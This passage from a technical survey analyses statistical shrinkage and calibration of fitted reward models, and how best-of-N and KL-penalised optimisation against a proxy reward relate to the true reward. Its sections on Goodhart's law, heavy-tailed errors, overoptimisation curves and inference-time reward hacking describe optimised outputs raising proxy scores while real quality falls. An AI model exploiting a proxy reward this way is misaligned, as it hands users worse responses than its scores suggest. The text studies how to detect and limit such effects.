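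The theory itself supports this objection. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, construct a corrected predictor from the angle between the fitted and true coefficients, whose cosine is the reward correlation ρ. They prove that its probabilities are right on average at every level, and that no other function of the fitted score comes closer to the true probabilities. They also prove that Platt scaling converges to this predictor as the held-out set grows, provided the link between log-odds and probabilities has the shape of a normal distribution function, which the logistic function closely approximates. In their simulation with 1,000 observations and 2,000 features, the Platt-scaled curves approached the theoretical one as the held-out set grew.

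Temperature scaling also requires few held-out comparisons. At γ² = 5 and κ = 0.2, a thousand of them give an estimate of τ with a standard error of about 7%. For a head with 4,096 weights and 20,480 comparisons, holding out a thousand raises κ only from 0.20 to 0.21.

However, τ differs from b: in this example, τ is 0.38 and b is 0.476. The gold difference remains uncertain even when the proxy is known, and averaging the logistic function over that uncertainty pulls the predicted probability towards 50%. The fitted temperature τ includes this effect, so it is smaller than b.

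| Treatment of a proxy difference of 3 | Result | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0 | |
| Divide by α⋆ | 2.0 | Gold difference that would give this proxy difference on average |
| Multiply by b | 1.4 | Average gold difference among pairs with this proxy difference |
| Multiply by τ | 1.1 | Log-odds that an annotator prefers A |

τ is the correction to use for predicting preference rates. Multiplying it by roughly √(1 + πγ²(1 − ρ²)/8), which is 1.25 here, gives the correction for the expected gold reward. This factor requires γ and ρ, so the estimate again depends partly on theory, although γ could be estimated from annotator agreement.

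#### What the theory adds

The theory's use of all the data, usually the first argument for it, is only a small advantage. A held-out set takes little data away from training, and a developer can instead fit τ to SLOE's leave-one-out predictions, which also use every comparison and don't require a value of γ.

A better argument for the equations is that they can forecast the effect of more data, because they can be solved again at a different κ. A held-out set measures only the current slope. If the developer in this example bought another 20,480 labels, κ would fall to 0.1, b would rise from 0.48 to 0.74 and accuracy would rise from 73% to 76%. The squared error left after multiplying by b would fall by half, from 1.43 to 0.71. One could try to extrapolate a learning curve from subsamples instead, but half of the current data would put κ at 0.4, where an unpenalised fit has no finite solution.

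The forecast assumes a fixed set of features, and measured learning curves for real reward models rise more slowly than the simple theory predicts. A developer should therefore test the forecast first by training on 80% of the data and predicting the result at 100%.

The theory can also help separate label noise from a shortage of data. An accuracy of 73% could mean γ² = 5 and κ = 0.2, in which case more comparisons could raise it towards 79%. It could also mean γ = 1.5 and plentiful data, in which case even the gold reward would score 73% and buying more labels would be a waste. For an unpenalised head, τ distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.38 in the first and close to 1 in the second. But a penalty or early stopping can bring τ close to 1 in both, and telling them apart then requires an estimate of γ.

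Finally, a single temperature gives every pair the same correction, and so provides no error bars for individual responses.

### When the assumptions fail

All the consistency proofs for estimating γ assume Gaussian features. Massa and colleagues argue that the average bias should stay the same whenever the held-out prediction is a sum of many small contributions. Sterzinger outlines a proof for independent features with light tails, but it lacks the step showing that no single fitted coefficient becomes too large.

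Yadlowsky and colleagues repeated their simulations with discrete, three-valued features like those Sur and Candès had used, and the corrected intervals still covered the truth about 90% of the time. They also fitted a model of glaucoma, an eye disease, to real data with 1,855 genetic variants and 10,134 people (κ = 0.18). Of these, 1,744 were random variants with no known link to the disease, so their p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. The corrected p-values were close to even, unlike the standard ones. This is encouraging because real data need not follow the logistic model exactly, although the researchers chose variants far apart on the genome to avoid correlated features.

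Language model embeddings may fit the assumptions behind these methods less well. In the earlier example, half of the pairs are near-duplicates with variance 0.1 and the rest have variance 1.9. At γ² = 5, Sterzinger's estimator would return a γ of about 1.5 instead of 2.24, even with unlimited data. SLOE would still measure η² correctly, but the equations that turn η² into γ would no longer be exact. Temperature scaling works better here because it finds the best single slope whatever the feature distribution. A developer can also plot held-out preference rates against proxy differences to see whether one slope is enough.

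Comparisons that share a prompt are a problem for every method. Pairs split from one ranking never contradict each other, so they stay separable in larger subsamples, and ProbeFrontier would overestimate γ. SLOE has the same weakness as ordinary GCV, and a held-out set has to include all or none of a prompt's comparisons.

#### Labels that do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

The simulations behind ProbeFrontier and SLOE draw their labels from the same logistic model that they fit, so they don't test either method under misspecification. The effect of randomly flipped labels on Sterzinger's estimator is easy to calculate. With 5% of labels flipped and γ² = 5, the estimate of γ is 1.7 instead of 2.24. The lower value is the signal strength of the shrunken reward one would get by fitting unlimited flipped data. Flips also make the labels harder to separate, so ProbeFrontier would underestimate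 γ as well.

Some related theory needs fewer assumptions about the labels. *Observable adjustments in single-index models for regularized M-estimators* (2022) derives corrections for bias and scale from observed data, for models in which the outcome depends on the features only through one linear combination. This includes labels flipped at a constant rate, but generally not labels from two groups of annotators with different rewards. *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) extends the SLOE formula to links other than the logistic function, but does not prove that it still converges.

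Held-out calibration can't reveal the flip rate either, because the same annotators label the held-out set. In the earlier example with 5% flips and κ of about 0.17, the correct b is 0.69. A temperature fitted to the held-out labels would be about 0.45. With clean labels it would be about 0.54, and the gap between 0.54 and 0.69 is the usual difference between τ and b. The lower temperature correctly predicts these annotators' choices, flips included, but understates how much better one response is than another. More held-out comparisons from the same annotators would only make the estimate of 0.45 more precise. To find the flip rate, the developer would need different evidence, such as careful relabelling of pairs where one response is clearly better.

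## Corrected rewards under optimisation

Multiplying every proxy reward by the shrinkage slope b makes the predicted reward differences right on average, but doesn't change which response best-of-N picks. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Whether or Where?* that no increasing transformation of the scores can change the gold reward from best-of-N, because that reward depends on the scores only through their ranks.

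Under a KL penalty τ, the correction only makes the penalty stronger. At κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, b is 0.48, so the correction is equivalent to raising the penalty from τ to 2.1τ. If the developer fixes the KL budget K instead of the penalty, the correction does not change the policy.

The correction changes the gain the developer should expect. This matters when deciding whether a larger N is worth the extra compute, or when adding the proxy reward to another score whose units are already meaningful, such as a safety score.

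### Selection among familiar responses

Suppose that the candidate responses come from the same distribution as the training responses, and that gold and proxy rewards are jointly Gaussian across the responses to a prompt, as they are for linear rewards with Gaussian features. Since γ is the standard deviation of the difference in gold reward between two independent responses, the gold reward of a single response has standard deviation S = γ/√2, or 1.58 at γ² = 5.

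Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an identity that makes the rest short. If a developer optimises r̂ under penalty τ, the gain in any other reward r is the covariance, under the starting policy, between r and the weight exp(r̂/τ) divided by its average. For jointly Gaussian rewards this is just the covariance of r and r̂ divided by τ, and the KL divergence is the variance of r̂ divided by 2τ². Eliminating τ gives

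gold gain = ρS√(2K) and apparent gain = Ŝ√(2K),

where Ŝ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and the apparent gain is the rise in average proxy reward. Their ratio, ρS/Ŝ, equals b. For best-of-N, the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian draws replaces √(2K), and the ratio is still b. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the Gaussian formula for a single reward. The version with ρ and b, and the figures below for γ² = 5 and N = 100, are unpublished calculations.

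| | Gold reward | Proxy, κ = 0.1 | Proxy, κ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent gain | 3.97 | 5.00 | 7.04 |
| Gold gain | 3.97 | 3.68 | 3.35 |
| Share of the apparent gain that is real | 100% | 74% | 48% |

Optimising against the proxy trained on less data raises that proxy's own score more but the gold reward less. A developer who compared reward models by how much optimisation raised their scores would therefore choose the wrong one. The loss in gold reward is still fairly modest. At κ = 0.2, selection achieves about 85% of what it would with the gold reward, and sampling 400 responses instead of 100 would make up the difference.

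These formulas describe the best possible policy for a given K, which training may not find. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated this limit for a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-N came close to it, but DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

A single factor can still matter a great deal if τ is the amount of gold reward that the developer would give up to avoid one unit of KL divergence. The net benefit is then the gold gain minus τK. Optimising the uncorrected proxy at κ = 0.2 uses 1/b², or 4.4, times as much KL as it should, and the net benefit is (b − ½)Ŝ²/τ. This is slightly negative because b is below ½, so the developer would have done better to leave the language model alone. Multiplying the proxy rewards by b before optimising gives 71% of the net benefit of optimising the gold reward. Developers who choose τ by trial and error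 probably make most of this correction without knowing it.

In this Gaussian setting, the gold reward keeps rising with K as long as ρ is positive. Limited data therefore explains a gap between apparent and real gains, but not a decline in gold reward. The theory also gives no reason to stop at any particular N, other than the compute that sampling takes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model optimisation as keeping only the cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold m, and let m grow. For a Gaussian goal and a Gaussian error, which may be correlated, the average goal grows in proportion to m. The constant of proportionality is b, the regression slope of the goal on the proxy. They call this case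 benign because the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected cases falls to zero. They assume that the error has a smaller variance than the goal, which is false at κ = 0.2, where the error's variance is 5.75 and the goal's is 5. But they need this assumption only to keep the slope positive, and α⋆ is positive here anyway.

### What makes the gold reward fall

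A decline must come from something that the Gaussian calculation leaves out. The usual explanations are heavy-tailed errors, responses unlike the training data, and a gold reward that is not linear in the features.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

A very high proxy reward can come from a high gold reward or from a large error. If errors are Gaussian, each extra unit of error is less likely than the one before, so an extreme score is still evidence of a good response. If errors follow a power law, a large error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score is mostly evidence of a large error.

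*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses proxies whose errors are independent of the goal. With Gaussian errors, the correlation between goal and proxy among the cases that score highest on the proxy falls extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a bounded goal, the average goal value levels off, so further optimisation neither helps nor harms. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than the goal's, the correlation among the top cases becomes negative, and further optimisation does harm.

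Gui and colleagues find the same three regimes for best-of-N with a bounded gold reward. In the heavy-tailed case, the gold reward eventually falls back to that of a random response. In their simulations with N up to 512, the gold reward always declined when the errors came from a Student's t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom the tail is still heavy, but the decline comes at some N beyond 512, so an experiment that stops there would not show it.

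Errors that depend on the goal can be worse than independent errors. Gui and colleagues show that even Gaussian errors can push best-of-N below random selection if their variance is largest for bad responses. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors occur mostly when the goal is low, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail speeds up this collapse, the reverse of what happens with independent errors.

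The danger of heavy-tailed errors from limited data comes from features that are rare and have little to do with quality. Heavy-tailed features alone do not create this danger. If all the features of some responses are larger by a common factor, their gold rewards and their errors grow together, and the expected gold reward is still b times the proxy.

Suppose one response in 10,000 contains an odd phrase with its own feature, and these responses are otherwise average. About four of 20,480 comparisons would include one. If the response with the phrase wins all four, which has a 1 in 16 chance, an unpenalised fit has no finite weight for the phrase, because raising the weight always raises the likelihood. Best-of-N then picks a response with the phrase whenever there is one among the N samples. With the other figures as in the table for κ = 0.2, the gold gain is 3.3 at N = 100, 3.9 at N =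 1,000 and 1.9 at N = 10,000.

So label noise can still cause a rise and then a fall if the features are far from Gaussian. A penalty would limit the weight on this phrase, but real responses contain many rare patterns, and some will have won their few comparisons by luck.

#### Unfamiliar responses

A kernel regression trained on one distribution can predict poorly on another, even with no label noise. With an effective ridge λₑ, the fit recovers a fraction s/(s + λₑ) of the gold coefficient along a direction with training variance s, so it recovers little of the coefficient along directions in which the training responses hardly differ.

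For example, let the gold reward be x − 2y, where x is how thorough a response is and y is how much of it is made up. In the training data the two are uncorrelated, x has variance 1, and y has variance 0.01 because few responses contain anything made up. If λₑ = 0.1, the average fit is 0.91x − 0.18y, whose correlation with the gold reward is 0.98 on the training distribution. Suppose the candidates instead come from a different language model, for which x and y both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.75. Among these candidates the correlation between gold and proxy rewards is −0.21, so selecting for the proxy makes responses worse from the start.

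If only a small share of candidates are like this, selection helps when N is small but starts to do harm once N is large enough for them to appear regularly.

#### A gold reward with diminishing returns

Suppose that more detail improves a response up to a point and then makes it tedious, so that the gold reward is ax − cx² for a feature x with unit variance, and the proxy is simply x. The gold gain is then

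a√(2K) − 2cK.

It rises like √K at first, peaks at K = a²/(8c²), and then falls. More comparisons do not help a linear head here because it cannot represent the curve.

### Measured overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the standard experiment in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and measured the gold reward as they optimised against the proxies. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward rose like √K and then declined. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied the number of comparisons, but found no law for data size as clean as the one for proxy size.

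Aouad and colleagues looked for that law. Their gold reward came from a model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 pairs of responses per prompt. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold gain that each proxy reached at any N.

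For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. These fits rule out growth as rapid as √M or M but barely distinguish √log M from log M, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √log M over log M when labels had no noise. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy and √log M slightly better for the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

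Their explanation is quite unlike regression. They treat every response as having its own independent gold reward, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a share p is relevant to any one prompt. The gain then cannot exceed what one would get by choosing the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws, or by using the whole KL budget:

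gold gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses. They conclude that K should grow like log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL.

In a regression, responses share features, so a comparison involving one response improves the estimates for all of them. At a fixed K, the gain approaches S√(2K) as data accumulates. In the Gaussian example, lowering κ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the gold gain by about 10%, and each further doubling of the data adds less. No term like log M limits the gain, and a large K does no harm.

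The experiment does not settle which account is right. None of the test responses appeared in training, so the independent-response model, taken literally, would predict no gain at all. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a measure of how well preferences generalise across prompts, but this does not explain the generalisation. Best-of-8,192 has a KL of only 8.0, so data could be the limiting factor at 300,000 comparisons only if p were below about 0.5%. However, all four functions they fitted grow without limit. They did not try a regression curve that levels off slowly, which might have fitted just as well.

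Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also varied the proxies' training data from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise. They mainly wanted to stop optimising at the right point. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the N at which the gold reward peaks, using a sample of responses with both gold and proxy scores.

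They justify it with a theorem that, for any bounded gold reward, the gold reward under best-of-N either moves in only one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. This is too strong, because Gui and colleagues prove only that the gold reward turns no more often than the *calibration curve*, which gives the average gold reward at each percentile of the proxy score. If that curve turns several times, the gold reward can too. Suppose that responses have reward 1 if their proxy scores are between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, or in the top 0.001%, and reward 0 otherwise. The average gold reward under best-of-N is then about 0.1 at N = 1, 0.93 at N = 30, 0.1 at N = 10,000 and nearly 1 at N = 1,000,000. Such a proxy may be rare, but a developer who stops increasing N when the gold reward first declines is assuming that the calibration curve has a single peak.

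### A solvable model with a poor judge

In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan solve a high-dimensional model in which the best number of samples is finite. A Bayesian linear regression, with a fixed ratio of features to data, draws k predictions for each input. A judge has its own target for the input and gives each prediction y the reward −(y − target)². The system then picks one prediction at random, favouring those with higher rewards. A temperature controls how strongly it favours them, and best-of-k is the limit of zero temperature.

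If the judge's target is close to the truth, the error falls as k grows. With a perfect judge and zero temperature, it falls as 1/k². If the target is far from the truth, the error can fall at first and then rise, in which case a finite k is best. A given k also has a best temperature, because strong selection amplifies the judge's mistakes.

Everything in this model is Gaussian, so the decline comes from the shape of the reward. With many samples and a low temperature, the chosen prediction ends up at the judge's target, so its error equals the judge's error. Overshooting cannot happen with a linear reward, because it has no target.

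Halder and Pehlevan tested the prediction on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct producing answers and Mistral-7B-Instruct judging them. The share of correct answers peaked at a finite k and at an intermediate temperature. These peaks match the theory only in shape, because Halder and Pehlevan did not predict their locations.

Halder and Pehlevan assume the judge's coefficients rather than fitting them to preference data. One could replace them with α⋆ times the true coefficients plus noise of size σ⋆, the form the logistic theory predicts for a fitted reward. Inflation would then affect the selection itself, because a target 1.5 times too large pulls predictions past the true values. Halder and Pehlevan do not make this calculation.

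### Corrections that change the ranking

The replica theory already includes one such correction, the matrix correction of Coolen and colleagues. With an unpenalised fit, every direction in feature space adds the same amount of noise to the proxy, but some directions carry much more of the gold reward than others. The matrix correction can shrink the less informative directions more.

Suppose κ = 0.2, γ² = 5, and half of the directions carry 95% of the variance of the gold reward. The best multipliers are then 0.55 for those directions and 0.13 for the rest, instead of 0.48 for all. This raises ρ from 0.845 to 0.89, and the gold gain by about 5% at every N. To set separate multipliers, a developer has to know the feature covariance and roughly how the gold reward is spread across directions. A well-chosen ridge penalty may give much of the same benefit with less effort.

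#### Pessimism

Pessimism means subtracting a measure of uncertainty from each response's reward before choosing the best. For linear rewards, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* constructs cases in which the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. Under the same assumptions about which responses the data covers, a pessimistic version has a shortfall of order √(p/n). The difference arises because estimated rewards remain unreliable for responses that the data rarely includes, and taking the maximum favours the estimates that are too high.

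That analysis does not specify the constant that multiplies the uncertainty. Replica theory could supply it through the earlier formula for the error bar on a reward difference. This error bar is proportional to |z|, the length of the feature difference.

Subtracting the error bar from the reward would hardly change the ranking in the setting where the formula is exact. With 4,096 Gaussian features, the length |z| varies by only about 1% from pair to pair, so an error bar of 1.4 varies by about 0.015. This pessimistic correction makes a difference only when some responses have unusually long feature vectors, and the Gaussian theory is least reliable in that case.

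*From Curiosity to Caution* measures how unfamiliar a response is without using a formula for the error. It trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's hidden states on typical responses, then subtracts a multiple of the small network's error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from best-of-N, first at the best N and then at N = 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks from other areas.

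| Test | Reward only | Reward minus unfamiliarity | Unfamiliarity only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The Gaussian theory predicts no declines, so it cannot explain the large ones in the first column. Pessimism greatly reduced them. On the two harder tests, however, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward worked best. That result reflects how poor this reward model was on those tasks more than how the two scores should be combined. Some of the improvement from pessimism may come from formatting. In the paper's example, the response that pessimism rejected was wrong and also ignored the required answer format.

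#### Ensembles

Averaging several reward models partly cancels their independent errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the expected gold reward of a policy optimised against the average of m models converges, at a rate of 1/√m, to the value it would have with infinitely many models. Averaging does not remove a bias that the models share, so that bias still affects the policy.

In the logistic theory, the fitted reward averaged over data sets is α⋆ times the gold reward, a bias that does not affect rankings. But an ensemble of linear heads trained on the same frozen features and comparisons is no better than one model, because the loss has a single minimum and every random seed leads to it, so all the heads have the same errors.

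Splitting the comparisons makes the errors independent but leaves less data for each model. If the full data set has κ = 0.1, each half has κ = 0.2. Averaging the two half-data models gives ρ = 0.913, compared with 0.845 for either one alone and 0.927 for a single model trained on all the data. The reward heads in an ensemble therefore need different features from one another, for example from different pretrained models. Training two models on separate halves is still useful as a check, since the variance of the difference between their predictions should be 2κσ⋆², or about 9.0 at κ = 0.2.

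#### Checking the highest-scoring responses

Accuracy and mean squared error weight all responses equally, but best-of-64 draws almost half of its picks from the top 1% of scores. The odd phrase in the earlier example appears in about one comparison in 5,000, so its effect on test accuracy would be too small to notice, yet it removes more than half of the gold gain at N = 10,000.

Gui and colleagues therefore look at the top of the calibration curve directly. Their statistic, the tail excess, is the average gold reward of the highest-scoring responses minus the average for all responses. A negative value is a warning to reduce N. They computed it for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. The tail excess for the top eighth of scores was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing code. With one of these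 reward models, the share of correct programs peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. Choosing N on half of the data raised accuracy on the other half by an average of about 9 points across the six combinations.

The same data also weaken the case against average measures. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as tail excess at predicting where a smaller N would help, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reward models that fail at the highest scores may usually be poor overall as well. But there were only nine clear cases to predict, and 32 responses per prompt are too few to measure the top 0.1% of scores.

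Tail calibration requires gold scores or new labels, and replica theory could supply a baseline for those labels. Suppose κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, and people compare the winner of best-of-100 with a fresh random response to the same prompt. The Gaussian theory predicts they will prefer the winner about 90% of the time, while the uncorrected proxy rewards imply about 96%. With 500 such labels, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the two predictions. A result well below 90% would mean that the highest-scoring responses have a problem that limited data and Gaussian features cannot explain, and that the developer should not rely on b when choosing N.
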